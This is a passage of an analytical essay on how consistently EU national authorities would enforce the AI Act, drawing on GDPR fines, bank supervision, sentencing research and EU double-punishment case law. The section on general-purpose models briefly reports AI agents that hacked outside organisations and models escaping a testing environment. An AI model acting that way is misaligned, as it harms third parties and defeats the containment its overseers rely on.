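The assumption that the three steps are independent is the less plausible one. A system that is hard to classify is often hard to assess as well, so disagreements will tend to fall on the same cases. Suppose the authorities always agree on half of all cases, and in the other half they agree 60%, 70% and 70% of the time at the three steps. The averages are still 80%, 85% and 85%, but the authorities agree at every step in about 65% of cases, compared with about 58% if the steps were independent. A consistently strict authority would have a similar effect, because it would disagree with a lenient one at every step of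 the same case.

The share of cases in which the authorities agree on classification, breach and remedy could be as high as 80%, if every disagreement over a breach or a remedy falls on a case where they already disagreed about the classification. It could be as low as 50%, if no case involves more than one disagreement. It is more likely to be above 58% than below.

Requiring authorities to agree at every step is also stricter than requiring them to agree on the result. One authority might order a vendor to withdraw a facial-expression module because it is banned emotion recognition. Another might classify the module as high-risk and order its withdrawal because the documentation is poor. They would disagree about the law, but the vendor would have to withdraw the module in both countries.

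### A forecast by type of case

A single figure for all AI cases would hide large differences between them. The next table therefore gives separate rates of agreement between two national authorities that both receive the same file soon after the relevant rules begin to apply. These rates are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Same classification | Same finding on breach | Same choice whether to fine | All three, if independent | All three, for any overlap |
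|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that does not tell users it is a machine | 98% | 95% | 75% | 70% | 68–75% |
| CV-ranking tool with doubtful training data | 95% | 75% | 70% | 50% | 40–70% |
| Tool that highlights "relevant" experience on CVs | 65% | 75% | 70% | 34% | 10–65% |

The Act almost completely settles the classification in the first two rows. The 65% in the third row is slightly below the agreement among the *ExploreGen* experts, who rated a mixture of clear and disputed uses. The 75% for a breach of the data rules is a little lower than the agreement among the raters who sorted the Act's requirements, because judging a real system is harder than sorting legal text and because the New York reviewers apparently did much worse. The figures for fines are based on the Clearview case, where 60% of pairs of authorities agreed on whether to fine. They are higher than 60% because Austria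 accounted for all of the disagreement.

On these assumptions, two authorities would disagree on at least one of the three decisions in about half of the high-risk cases that both examined, with a plausible range of about 30% to 70%. For simple transparency breaches, they would disagree in about 30% of cases, nearly always about the penalty. Authorities that agree to impose a fine may still disagree on the amount. Under the GDPR, three national policies once gave starting fines for the same company that differed by a factor of almost 25, and the AI Act has no common starting amounts either.

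The forecast also leaves out the choice of whom to inspect, which is likely to vary more than any other step. If two authorities each independently choose 5 of the same 100 hiring tools to examine, a tool chosen by the first has only a 5% chance of being chosen by the second. Complaints and press coverage will draw authorities to some of the same companies, as they did with Clearview and ChatGPT, but minor vendors will attract little of either. After inspection, the size of the fine is likely to vary most, followed by findings on open-ended duties such as data governance. Classification of the listed uses should vary least.

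### Which comparison is the best guide

Data protection authorities are the closest comparison. They apply the same EU law in many countries, with different budgets and national procedures, and several of them will also enforce the AI Act. The evidence from their work is thin, consisting of a few prominent cases and some published policies. It is a good guide to where authorities will differ, but not to how often they will.

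American bank supervision comes next. The fixed rotation makes its measurements far more reliable, and the influence of local interests that it revealed probably exists in Europe too. But bank examiners share a rating scale, have long experience and visit the same banks repeatedly. AI authorities have none of these advantages, so the gap between the bank agencies probably underestimates the gap to expect between them.

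The best data on inconsistency come from judges in a single courthouse, who are also the group least like AI authorities. They work under the same appeal court and often know each other's habits, so they should be more consistent than officials in Rome and Nicosia. But a judge usually sentences alone, while an authority's decision passes through several people, which evens out individual reactions. If three officials judged a case independently and averaged their proposed fines, the random part of their disagreement would shrink by about 42%. Differences in policy between two authorities would remain, because everyone in an authority follows the same policy. The judges' data are therefore most useful as evidence that pattern noise can be as large as level noise. The figures for months in prison cannot be used to forecast fines.

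### General-purpose models

Less inconsistency should be expected for general-purpose models, because only the AI Office enforces the duties that apply to them. The law can still be unclear. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, which raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Twenty-seven separate enforcers could have answered that question differently for the same incident, whereas a single enforcer should apply the same reading of the law to both companies, even if that reading is wrong.

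Some inconsistency can survive within a single office. Bank examiners in the same agency departed from the expected rating by slightly more than the average gap between federal and state agencies. The AI Office could likewise treat similar cases differently in 2026 and 2028, and it will have so few cases that it would be hard to tell whether the facts or the officials had changed. Chance can also affect which companies it examines, because its safety unit is small. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post. An enforcer that depends on such disclosures will learn more about the companies that publish their failures.

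The forecast of about 50% still applies to a start-up's CV-ranking tool built on a licensed model, which national authorities supervise.

### Data that would correct the forecast

The most useful correction would be a study in which real authorities judge the same file. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt. Five experts judge 37 requirements that a software tool drew up for two open-source AI systems. For each criterion, the paper reports alpha with a margin of uncertainty and the share of expert pairs who fall on the same side of a pass mark. That share is more useful here because it converts directly into the chance that two deciders would disagree.

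If all 27 countries took part, each file would yield 351 pairs of decisions. The pairs would overlap heavily, so researchers would learn much more from thirty varied files than from three. Each authority should record its classification, its finding and its proposed fine separately. Researchers could then replace the assumed percentages with measured ones and see how often disagreements at different steps occur in the same cases. For the CV-ranking tool, good standards might raise agreement on the breach from 75% to 90%, but that would raise agreement on every step only from 50% to 60%. Raising agreement on whether to fine from 70% to 90% would instead lift it to 64%.

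The EU ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images provides a natural test of consistency. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Many such apps are available in every member state, so researchers could list them, wait a year and compare what each authority did. They would need records of each country's complaints, inspections and closed files as well as its fines.

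## Does inconsistent enforcement matter?

Two national authorities might disagree on half of the high-risk cases they both examine without making anyone worse off. Whether such disagreement does harm depends on what companies and the public are entitled to, what companies can predict, and whether a company can choose which authority judges it.

### Is unequal treatment unjust in itself?

*Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, quotes the US attorney general Robert Jackson, who told Congress in 1940 that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on the judge's personality. This objection has two premises: like cases deserve like treatment, and the cases are alike. Greece fined Clearview €20 million over its face database, while Austria did not fine it. If the two cases were alike, one of the authorities seems to have acted unjustly.

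The law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike adds nothing. An official needs some other standard to decide which cases are alike and what treatment they deserve, and that standard already settles each case. If the law required Greece's €20 million fine, Austria made a mistake by not fining Clearview, and Clearview has no complaint against Greece. If the law required no fine, Greece made a mistake, which would have been just as bad if Austria had never opened a case. On this view, the difference between the two decisions is evidence that a regulator erred, but it is not a second wrong.

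*Consistency in Administrative Law* (Perry 2023) gives an example that is hard to fit into this view. Two people make the same visa application, and the law requires the officer to refuse both, but the officer grants one. The refused applicant got exactly what the law required, but still seems to have a fair complaint. Perry does not conclude that officials should repeat their mistakes, since the wrongful imprisonment of one innocent person is no reason at all to imprison another. Perry's principle is narrower. If an official decided the earlier case correctly, fairness gives some reason to decide the next like case the same way. The legal scholar Peters also accepts that the traditional slogan is a tautology. Peters identifies a different principle that is not a tautology, in which one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat another person the same way, but ultimately rejects it too.

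Westen's objection is also weaker where the law has no single right answer. Waldron (2008), in *Lucky in Your Judge*, imagines two careful judges, neither bound by guidelines. One would give a forger 15 years and an armed robber 30, while the other would give them 5 and 10. Both consider robbery twice as serious. But if the first judge sentences the forger and the second sentences the robber, the forger serves 15 years and the robber 10. Each judge applied a reasonable scale, so nobody can trace the unfairness to one judge's error, and it appears only when someone compares the two sentences.

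Fines under the AI Act are closer to Waldron's example than to the visa case, because the Act sets maximum amounts but no starting points. An Irish fine of €2 million and an Italian fine of €8 million for the same breach could both be lawful, and the company fined in Italy would still have reason to object. Westen's analysis fits much better when the question is whether a system is banned. If the law gives one answer, a company that received the wrong one can complain about the error without mentioning anyone else.

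Waldron cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that treating people worse than they deserve is usually more serious than treating them differently from others. An authority with limited staff should therefore correct a fine on an innocent company before it adjusts two unequal but lawful fines to match.

Waldron also makes an exception for separate legal systems. If one country permits an act and its neighbour forbids it, no single authority has treated like cases differently. This exception covers the parts of the penalty rules that the AI Act leaves to national legislators. It does not cover the bans, because they are EU rules that 27 countries apply on the EU's behalf. The people these rules protect can also object to inconsistent enforcement, as companies can. On paper, the Greek decision protected everyone in Greece from Clearview, while the Austrian one protected a single person,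 although people in both countries have the same rights under the regulation.

### Following an earlier decision

Perry uses a British case to draw practical advice from the narrow principle. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey spent 18 years in prison for a murder before it emerged that police had fabricated the evidence against them. Different assessors set their compensation. One deducted 10% from Robinson's because of his criminal record, and the other deducted 25% from Hickey's, although Hickey's record was no worse. The courts let both figures stand because each was reasonable on its own. In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham added that the second assessor was not entitled to follow a decision he thought wrong.

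Perry disagrees. Suppose the two assessors were equally likely to be right. The second would then have had the same chance of being right whether he copied the 10% or used his own figure, and if 10% was right, copying it would also have treated the two men equally. A later official should therefore follow an earlier one unless the later one is more likely to be right, for example because of better evidence or greater expertise. If the Italian authority had already decided that a CV-ranking tool's training data was adequate, an equally competent Irish authority with the same evidence should accept that decision.

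The advice works well for two officials but less well for 27. If every authority follows the first, the first one's mistakes spread across the Union, and the later decisions provide no independent evidence of them.

### When is it better for a rule to be settled than settled right?

Companies have to design their products before an authority examines them, so they need to know what it will require. In a passage Fischman quotes, US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that it can be more important that a rule be "settled than that it be settled right". His argument is most convincing where people mainly need to do the same thing. For example, developers, social networks and news agencies that want to recognise AI-made images need a common machine-readable mark, and the choice among workable formats matters much less.

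The facial-expression module is different. If every authority accepted it as a measure of attentiveness, vendors would have legal certainty, but employers in 27 countries could use a practice that the Act bans. A wrong interpretation that every authority applies is worth accepting only if it does less harm than the uncertainty it removes, and it is safer where someone can correct it quickly.

Decisions can be predictable without being consistent. Waldron retells a story in which a Chicago prosecutor and a defence lawyer went through a list of 28 judges to agree on one for a series of cases. The defence lawyer rejected one judge as likely to give convicted clients the maximum sentence and another as easily confused by newspaper editorials. The lawyers could plan around the judges because they knew them. Asylum lawyers can do something similar. According to Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette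 in an Administrative Law Context*, Chinese applicants had a 7% chance of success in the Atlanta immigration court and a 76% chance in Orlando.

Waldron does not think this kind of predictability answers the objection, because the result still depends on who decides and not on the reasons in the law. That is right as a point about justice, but a company planning its spending can cope with predictable strictness much more easily than with unpredictable reactions. Pattern noise therefore damages planning more than level noise does. A vendor can budget for the Italian authority usually demanding more than the Irish one, but not if it cannot tell whether the authority will care most about training data, paperwork or human oversight.

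The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that unpredictability gives people much ground for complaint. In a conversation that Waldron reports, Dworkin argued that governments upset people's plans all the time, for example by closing a naval base, and that this alone wrongs nobody. Waldron was unsure whether to accept this. Dworkin's argument seems weaker for fines, because a fine blames a company for a choice, and the company can fairly ask what the standard was when it made that choice.

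### The price of independent deciders

In *Learning to live with unequal justice*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky argues that some inconsistency in asylum decisions is worth tolerating. Similar claims will sometimes end differently because deciders are human, asylum claims arouse strong feelings, and no legislature can prescribe a result for every set of facts. Training and more detailed rules would help a little, but dramatic gains in consistency would require drastic measures, such as quotas for approvals or punishment for officials whose decisions stand out. Legomsky rejects these measures because they would stop officials from deciding independently, and considers that worse than the inconsistency.

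Taylor's account of American agencies explains why the loss would be serious. The officials who decide such cases usually work for the agency involved, which has an interest in the outcome. Supervisors with the power to make decisions uniform could also use it to steer them in the agency's favor. A market surveillance authority that disciplined staff for proposing unusually high fines might get uniform fines, but its staff would also learn not to propose a high fine when a case deserved one.

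Legomsky's argument justifies only differences that come from honest judgement. State bank examiners gave milder ratings when local unemployment was high, probably because they worried about the local economy. If so, removing that leniency would have made them more independent. Much of the gap between New York City's enforcers and the state auditors probably came from less thorough checks, so it does not deserve protection as independent judgement either.

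AI authorities also differ from judges in that they choose and investigate their own cases. An individual official's freedom from supervision therefore matters less than the whole authority's freedom from ministers and companies. Requiring officials in one authority to follow a common method would do little to reduce the authority's independence, but a minister's instruction to go easy on a local company would reduce it a great deal.

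### When companies can choose their regulator

Suppose that a company sells hiring software in three countries. After examining the same product, the first country's authority would demand no changes, the second would demand a fix that costs €1 million to develop, and the third would demand one that costs €3 million. The dearest fix also satisfies the other two authorities. What the company pays depends on which authorities have jurisdiction:

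| Who decides | What the company pays |
|---|---|
| All three authorities, and the company sells one design everywhere | €3 million |
| One authority for all three countries, chosen at random | €1.33 million on average |
| One authority for all three countries, chosen by the company | Nothing |

If all three authorities had demanded the average, €1.33 million, the company would have paid that amount in every row. Because they disagree, it pays €1.67 million more in the first row and nothing in the last. The same disagreement therefore makes enforcement stricter in one legal system and laxer in another.

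Both effects grow with the number of authorities. If the strictness of authorities' demands follows a bell curve, the strictest of 27 will typically be about two standard deviations above the average and the mildest about two below. With three authorities, the strictest and mildest will typically be less than one standard deviation from the average.

The first row assumes that the company stays in the strictest country. Staying costs an extra €2 million, so the company will withdraw if it expects to earn less than that from sales there. The first row also assumes that the €3 million fix would satisfy every authority. If the €1 million fix and the €3 million fix dealt with different problems, one design for all three countries would cost €4 million, and if the two authorities wanted opposite things, no single design would work.

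The AI Act has no lead authority, so a start-up that sells a hiring tool across the Union is in the first row. The GDPR puts companies with an EU office closer to the last row. Ireland's corporate taxes drew Meta, Google, Apple, LinkedIn and TikTok to put their European headquarters there, and their location also made the Irish data protection authority their regulator (PPC Land, 2026). Low taxes alone could explain that choice, so it is poor evidence that companies shop for lenient regulators. The mortgage lender Countrywide, which changed its federal supervisor after the existing ones questioned its practices, is a more direct example, but it is only one case.

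The ruling that annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI shows how a company could do this deliberately. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue, in an analysis reported by PPC Land, that a foreign company can now launch a product without an EU office, wait to see which authorities open cases, and then set up a real subsidiary in whichever country it prefers. Every case without a final decision would move to that country. They add that the Rome court never held that Ireland could judge what OpenAI did before it had an Irish office, so perhaps no authority can. The ruling came from a single judge at first instance, so another court could still decide differently.

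Other authorities can sometimes bring a lenient decision closer to the average. When the Irish authority drafted a decision about WhatsApp, eight national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board ordered a substantially higher fine. This gives companies less reason to choose a lenient regulator, but it can't help if the lead authority never drafts a decision.

### What uncertain standards do to compliance

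Inconsistency also affects companies that no authority ever examines, because they decide how careful to be by guessing what an authority would require. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), by the economist John Calfee and the law professor Richard Craswell, concludes that uncertainty about a legal standard can make companies either too careful or too careless.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that authorities demand safeguards costing €1 million on average, but differ around that figure along a bell curve. A company does not know which authority will examine it. If it has spent less than that authority demands, it pays a €2 million fine. The company chooses the spending that minimises:

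expected cost = spending + €2 million × chance that the authority demands more

| Standard deviation of authorities' demands | What the company spends |
|---|---|
| None (all demand exactly €1 million) | €1 million |
| €0.2 million | €1.33 million |
| €0.5 million | €1.48 million |
| €1 million | Nothing |

When authorities' demands vary little, a little extra spending meets almost all of them and is worth the cost, but each extra euro satisfies few additional authorities when the demands vary widely. At a standard deviation of €1 million, an extra euro never reduces the expected fine by more than about 80 cents, so the company is better off spending nothing and hoping for a lenient authority.

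A larger fine does not solve the problem. If the authorities' demands have a standard deviation of €1 million, the company spends nothing until the fine reaches roughly €2.8 million, and then its spending jumps to about €1.5 million. No fine makes it spend the €1 million that authorities demand on average. The company will take the right level of care only if the authorities agree more closely on what they require.

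The fine in the model already includes the chance of being caught. A €40 million fine with a 5% chance of inspection has the same effect as a €2 million fine with certain inspection. Courts reduce the expected fine further. According to PPC Land, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is being contested. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but annulled its €746 million fine, the second largest, because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent. Companies that expect such outcomes are more likely to behave like the one in the last row of the table.

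Real companies are less calculating than the model assumes. They do not know the spread, and many also fear bad publicity or losing customers, which would lead them to spend more. The model does show that disagreement about what the law requires matters more than disagreement about the size of the fine. If the standard is clear, a company that cares only about its average costs will react the same way to a guaranteed fine of €5 million as to an even chance of €10 million or nothing. Small companies are an exception because they cannot lose more than their assets. For a company with assets of €3 million, the guaranteed fine costs €3 million, while the even chance costs €1.5 million on average.

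### What several enforcers can add

If one authority misses a breach, another may catch it. Suppose each of 27 authorities has a 5% chance of examining a particular hiring tool and finding the breach in it. If they choose their cases independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. Other countries can then learn of the breach even if the decision doesn't apply there, because each authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about any measure it takes.

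The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each authority has a 2% chance of wrongly ruling against a lawful product, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 42%. Appeals can correct some of these mistakes, but a small vendor may not be able to afford to appeal. In both cases the combined chance would be lower in practice, because complaints and news reports lead authorities to the same companies, and authorities read each other's decisions.

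Independent decisions can also expose a mistake that a single authority would repeat. Suppose a new question has one right answer and each authority has a 60% chance of finding it. If 26 authorities copy the first, the whole Union is right 60% of the time. If five decide independently and the rest adopt the majority view, the Union is right 68% of the time, and if all 27 decide independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time. This is the best argument against Perry's advice to follow the earlier official. The gain disappears if the authorities share the same misconception, and it becomes a loss if each is more likely to be wrong than right. The gain also requires somebody to compare the answers and settle the question, which the EU Court of Justice can do when a national court asks it.

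Waldron notes that federations sometimes value differences between their states as experiments, and differences in enforcement could be used the same way. For example, one authority might send warnings about unlabelled chatbots while another fines at once, and after a year both could check how many chatbots carried a label. But authorities rarely record what happened after a decision, and without those records they can't tell which method worked better. The companies under each authority would also need to be similar at the start, since either method would look better with more compliant companies.

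The value of local knowledge is harder to test. Hungarian officials are more likely than officials in Brussels to notice that a tool misreads Hungarian job titles. But officials close to an industry also have a reason to protect it. In American banking, states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, which suggests the examiners' local knowledge did not make up for their leniency.

### Two punishments for one act

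Several enforcers can also punish a company more than once for the same conduct. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a second criminal trial or punishment for an offence after a final acquittal or conviction anywhere in the Union. The rule extends to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal. In March 2022 the EU Court of Justice decided two cases about what the rule allows.

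The first concerned bpost, the Belgian postal company, which changed its discounts for bulk mail in 2010. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million in July 2011 for discriminating between customers. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it almost €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position with the same discounts, after taking the earlier fine into account. A Brussels court later annulled the postal regulator's fine because the discounts were not discriminatory. Bpost then argued that the second fine was unlawful because the company had been acquitted.

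In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that two cases concern the same offence if they rest on identical facts, even if the laws protect different interests. But it allowed both cases to go ahead, under certain conditions, when the authorities apply different laws with different aims. Clear rules must let the company foresee that both laws may apply and that the authorities will coordinate. The authorities must also actually coordinate, act close together in time, and keep the total penalty in proportion to the offence. The court regarded 17 months between the two decisions as close enough, given how complex competition cases are. It left the Belgian court to check whether the authorities had met all the conditions.

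The second case concerned two authorities applying the same law. Germany's competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million for a cartel with its rival Nordzucker. Its decision mentioned a telephone call in which the companies discussed the Austrian market, and Austria's authority then brought its own case, based partly on that call. *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling as allowing Austria to punish the effects in Austria as long as the German decision had not already been based on them. The court also held that the protection against duplicate proceedings applies even if a company cooperated and so received no fine.

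For the recruitment software, the *bpost* conditions would probably govern a GDPR fine followed by an AI Act fine, and the sugar case would be the nearest guide to two AI Act fines from different countries. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* notes that national penalties under the Act must respect the ban on double punishment. The Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* also requires authorities to consider fines that others have already imposed on the same operator for the same infringement. These limits matter because the Act bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover, so if 27 authorities each imposed the full 7% for a banned system, the total would be 189% of a year's turnover.

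The ban on double punishment can also protect a company from a stricter authority. If a mild authority were the first to reach a final decision, and that decision covered the product's effects across the Union, the company could argue that no other authority may act. A company that expects this will cooperate eagerly with the mildest authority. Authorities could prevent this by limiting each decision to effects in their own country, but the company would then face more proceedings.

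### Sorting the cases

Inconsistency does the most harm where a company can choose which authority oversees it, because the most lenient authority then sets the standard for everyone. It also does harm where authorities disagree widely about what the law requires and the expected fine is low, because companies then gain by not complying. Differences caused by local interests or staff shortages are harmful too. They bring none of the benefits of independent judgement, and the people they leave unprotected, such as applicants rejected by an unlawful tool, will often never know they had grounds for complaint.

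Many differences do little or no harm. One authority might warn a small shop about a missing chatbot notice while another fines a similar shop €2,000. If both shops add the notice within a week, the difference is slightly unfair but customers lose nothing. Two authorities might order the same product withdrawn for different legal reasons. This does little damage, at least until a similar product appears that only one of the reasons covers. Differences in national penalty laws may also do little harm, since companies can look them up in advance.

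Inconsistency helps when a question is new, the authorities have looked at it independently, and they publish their reasons. This applies to the first decisions on a tool that interviews job applicants by itself, because nobody yet knows which objections will matter. A lone strict authority can also help if it is right and the company sells one design everywhere, since its order then protects people in countries whose authorities missed the problem. These benefits shrink once a question becomes routine, as with ordinary CV-ranking tools, but the burden on companies and applicants continues.

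## What brings regulators closer together, and at what cost?

Ways to narrow differences between officials range from having them discuss their cases to replacing all the authorities with one. In between, each stronger measure leaves less of the decision to the official who handled the case. The evidence is best for the lightest measures, because researchers could test them in ordinary offices.

### Conferring about cases

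In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met every week to discuss sentences before imposing them. In these "sentencing councils", the judge in charge of a case heard colleagues' recommendations but chose the sentence alone. Theodore Levin, a Detroit judge, reported that the meetings affected about a third of sentences, according to the law professor Daniel Ho.

A changed sentence is not necessarily closer to what other judges would have given. In Chicago and Brooklyn, the councils removed only about 10% of the sentencing disparity in the cases they heard. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) found even less improvement. It compared disparity before and after the councils began, using about 8,500 sentences from the three courts and from Philadelphia, which had no council. Disparity fell in seven of the 30 combinations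 of court, crime and type of sentence, rose in eight and did not change in fifteen.

In Chicago, disparity fell in four categories and rose in one, while in Brooklyn it rose in six and fell in none. The Chicago judges tried to reach a consensus. In Brooklyn, three judges went through many cases quickly while colleagues waited their turn, and nobody minded much if they disagreed. The Federal Judicial Center suggests that hearing other views without trying to reconcile them may have made the Brooklyn judges more attached to their own. Three courts are too few to confirm this.

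The two findings about Brooklyn are compatible, because a meeting can make judges' sentences more similar in the cases they discuss while their general attitudes diverge. The before-and-after comparison could also reflect changes in the cases themselves.

One proposal was to make the sentencing judge adopt the median of the recommended sentences. If three judges' recommendations vary at random around the same average, their median varies about a third less than one judge's choice. That reduction is much larger than the 10% that discussion achieved, but the judge would often have to impose the sentence a colleague recommended.

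### Peer review among inspectors

The best evidence on any of these tools comes from restaurant inspections in King County, which includes Seattle. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two visited the same restaurants, scored them separately and then compared their scores.

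Inspectors who saw the same kitchen at the same moment disagreed in 60% of inspections. For example, two inspectors who watched a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs disagreed about whether it was a violation. In weekly sessions, the group used such disagreements to find the most confusing parts of the health code and write guidance on them.

Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors found by 17 to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited violations before, so the differences between inspectors narrowed. Because participants were chosen at random, peer review likely caused these changes.

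Ho and Elias (2019) acknowledge in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that substantial differences between inspectors remained. The county kept the joint inspections but reduced them to once a month or every two months. The main drawback is the time they take. Two inspectors working together cover about half as many restaurants as they would separately, so one shared day a week reduces each participant's inspections by roughly 10%, and training takes additional time. Inspectors give up almost no freedom, because each still decides alone on the other days. But their decisions became more alike because they became stricter, and the trial did not test whether every extra violation they recorded was correct.

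Other kinds of review have worked less well. For nearly 15 years, staff lawyers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals checked a random 5 to 10% of judges' draft decisions and told the judges about legal errors. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The programme also had to produce an accuracy score for the board, which created an incentive not to look too hard for errors. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) describes a trial of outside scientific review for patent applications that cost more than expected and had weaker results.

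### Deciding the same file

Inspectors from Rome and Dublin cannot easily work together every week, but they could separately decide the same file, then compare and discuss their answers. Market surveillance authorities already meet under the European AI Board, which could run this exercise with a few files each year.

Nobody seems to have tested whether regular exercises of this kind bring national authorities closer together. The King County trial is encouraging because it also began with separate decisions on identical facts. Its organisers then turned the disagreements into guidance, and the Brooklyn council suggests that exercises without that step may achieve less. Authorities should also write down their answers before the discussion, or the most confident one may sway the rest. The exercise doesn't restrict their freedom, since an authority in the minority can still decide its next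 real case as it likes.

### A common method for fines

Guidelines limit officials more, even when they are advisory. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out a method for data protection authorities in five steps:

1. Decide whether the breaches come from one course of conduct or several. The legal maximum covers linked breaches together but separate ones individually.
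2. Set a starting amount. A breach of low seriousness starts at up to 10% of the legal maximum, a medium one at 10 to 20%, and a serious one at 20 to 100%. The authority can then reduce this amount for companies with a turnover below €500 million.
3. Raise or lower the amount for the company's behaviour, such as earlier breaches or efforts to limit the damage.
4. Check that the result does not exceed the legal maximum.
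5. Check that it is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if not.

The guidelines illustrate the second step with a social media company that sells its users' sensitive data. It has a turnover of €200 million, so the maximum fine is €20 million. The authority considers the breach serious and chooses half the maximum, €10 million. For a company of this size, it can reduce this to between 15% and 50% of the amount, and it chooses 40%, or €4 million. If the authority then added a quarter for an earlier breach, the fine would be €5 million. This is below the maximum, so it would stand unless the last check showed it to be disproportionate.

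Another authority could follow the same steps and start much lower or higher. For a serious breach by this company, any starting amount from €600,000 to €10 million is within the guidelines. The range is widest for fairly small companies:

| Company's turnover | Starting amount for a serious breach | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | €8,000 to €80,000 | 10 |
| €2 million to €10 million | €12,000 to €400,000 | 33 |
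| €10 million to €50 million | €60,000 to €2 million | 33 |
| €50 million to €100 million | €320,000 to €4 million | 13 |
| €100 million to €250 million | €600,000 to €10 million | 17 |
| €250 million to €500 million | €1.6 million to €20 million | 13 |
| Over €500 million | 0.8% to 4% of turnover | 5 |

Part of each range reflects differences in company size within the band, since larger companies should usually get higher amounts. Two authorities dealing with the same company should therefore set amounts closer together than the last column suggests.

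The method is a real improvement for large companies. Under the national policies that the Future of Privacy Forum compared, the highest starting fine for the same company was almost 25 times the lowest. Under the common method, the amount for that company's gravest breaches ranges from about €4 million to about €20 million. The old Danish starting fine would be at the bottom of that range, and the Dutch one would have to rise more than fivefold to reach the range.

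Authorities keep much of their discretion. They can skip the reduction for size, set fixed fines for some breaches and move the final amount anywhere up to the legal maximum. The EDPB says it aims to harmonise starting points and methods, but not outcomes. Authorities do not have to publish their starting amounts, which makes it hard to check whether they used the method properly.

The first step also leaves room for disagreement. The guidelines give the example of a data broker that collects people's purchase histories without a legal basis, does not tell them and ignores their requests for access. The guidelines treat these breaches as linked, so one maximum fine covers them all. Clearview's conduct was similar, yet a year after the guidelines appeared the Dutch authority apparently fined it for separate breaches. The authority may have had good reasons to treat the case differently.

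There seems to be no published study of whether fines have moved closer together since 2023. The law firm Keller and Heckman's *Thought the Top 250 GDPR Fines Were High?* compared 307 earlier fines with the draft method and found that 75% fell in the range for breaches of low seriousness, even though authorities had called some of those breaches severe. The share was 97% for companies with a turnover above €250 million, but for those below €50 million, 83% of the fines fell in the range for serious breaches. The firm left out most fines under €40,000, so the figure for small companies is probably too high. If authorities follow the method, fines should rise for large companies and perhaps fall for some small ones.

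National fines under the AI Act appear to have no equivalent of this method, and copying the GDPR percentages would not work for every company. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine for a banned system is €35 million, so the choices made in the social media example would give a starting amount of €7 million. But the AI Act already lowers the maximum for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €8 million faces at most 7% of turnover, or €560,000. Also applying the GDPR reduction for a company of that size would cut the starting amount to at most €11,200 for the worst breach, which would hardly deter anyone.

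### Overruling the lead authority

In cross-border GDPR cases, the other authorities can also force a change to the lead authority's draft decision. They have four weeks to object, and if the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB makes a binding decision. Most of these disputes have been about the size of the fine, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB provides insights on GDPR fine calculations*.

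| Case | Lead authority | Fine in the draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, December 2020 | Ireland | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, September 2021 | Ireland | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Accor, August 2022 | France | €100,000 | €600,000 |
| Facebook, January 2023 | Ireland | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta's data transfers to the US, May 2023 | Ireland | None | €1.2 billion |

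The final fine was higher than the draft in all five cases. This brought the Irish authority closer to its stricter colleagues, but the increases overstate the difference in strictness. In the Facebook case, for example, the EDPB found an additional breach because Meta had no valid legal basis for personalised advertising.

Binding decisions can also improve the shared method for calculating fines. In the WhatsApp case, the EDPB ruled that an authority must take every linked breach into account when it sets a fine, not only the most serious one. It later added this rule to its fining guidelines, so the ruling now affects how authorities calculate other companies' fines.

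This tool takes more authority from the official in charge than any other existing tool. The Irish investigators had spent years on these cases, and officials who had seen only the file overruled them on the size of the fines. The procedure also adds months to each case.

In November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation on cross-border GDPR cases that deals with some of the delay. From April 2027, lead authorities will normally have 15 months to prepare a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. They must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, which should reveal disagreements before the investigation ends. The regulation harmonises only procedure, so it should reduce differences in speed more than differences in fines.

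### What the AI Act has instead

The AI Act has nothing as strong for the systems that national authorities supervise, because the AI Board is only advisory. Marcelin notes researchers' concern that the Act's mostly decentralised design could lead to uneven enforcement.

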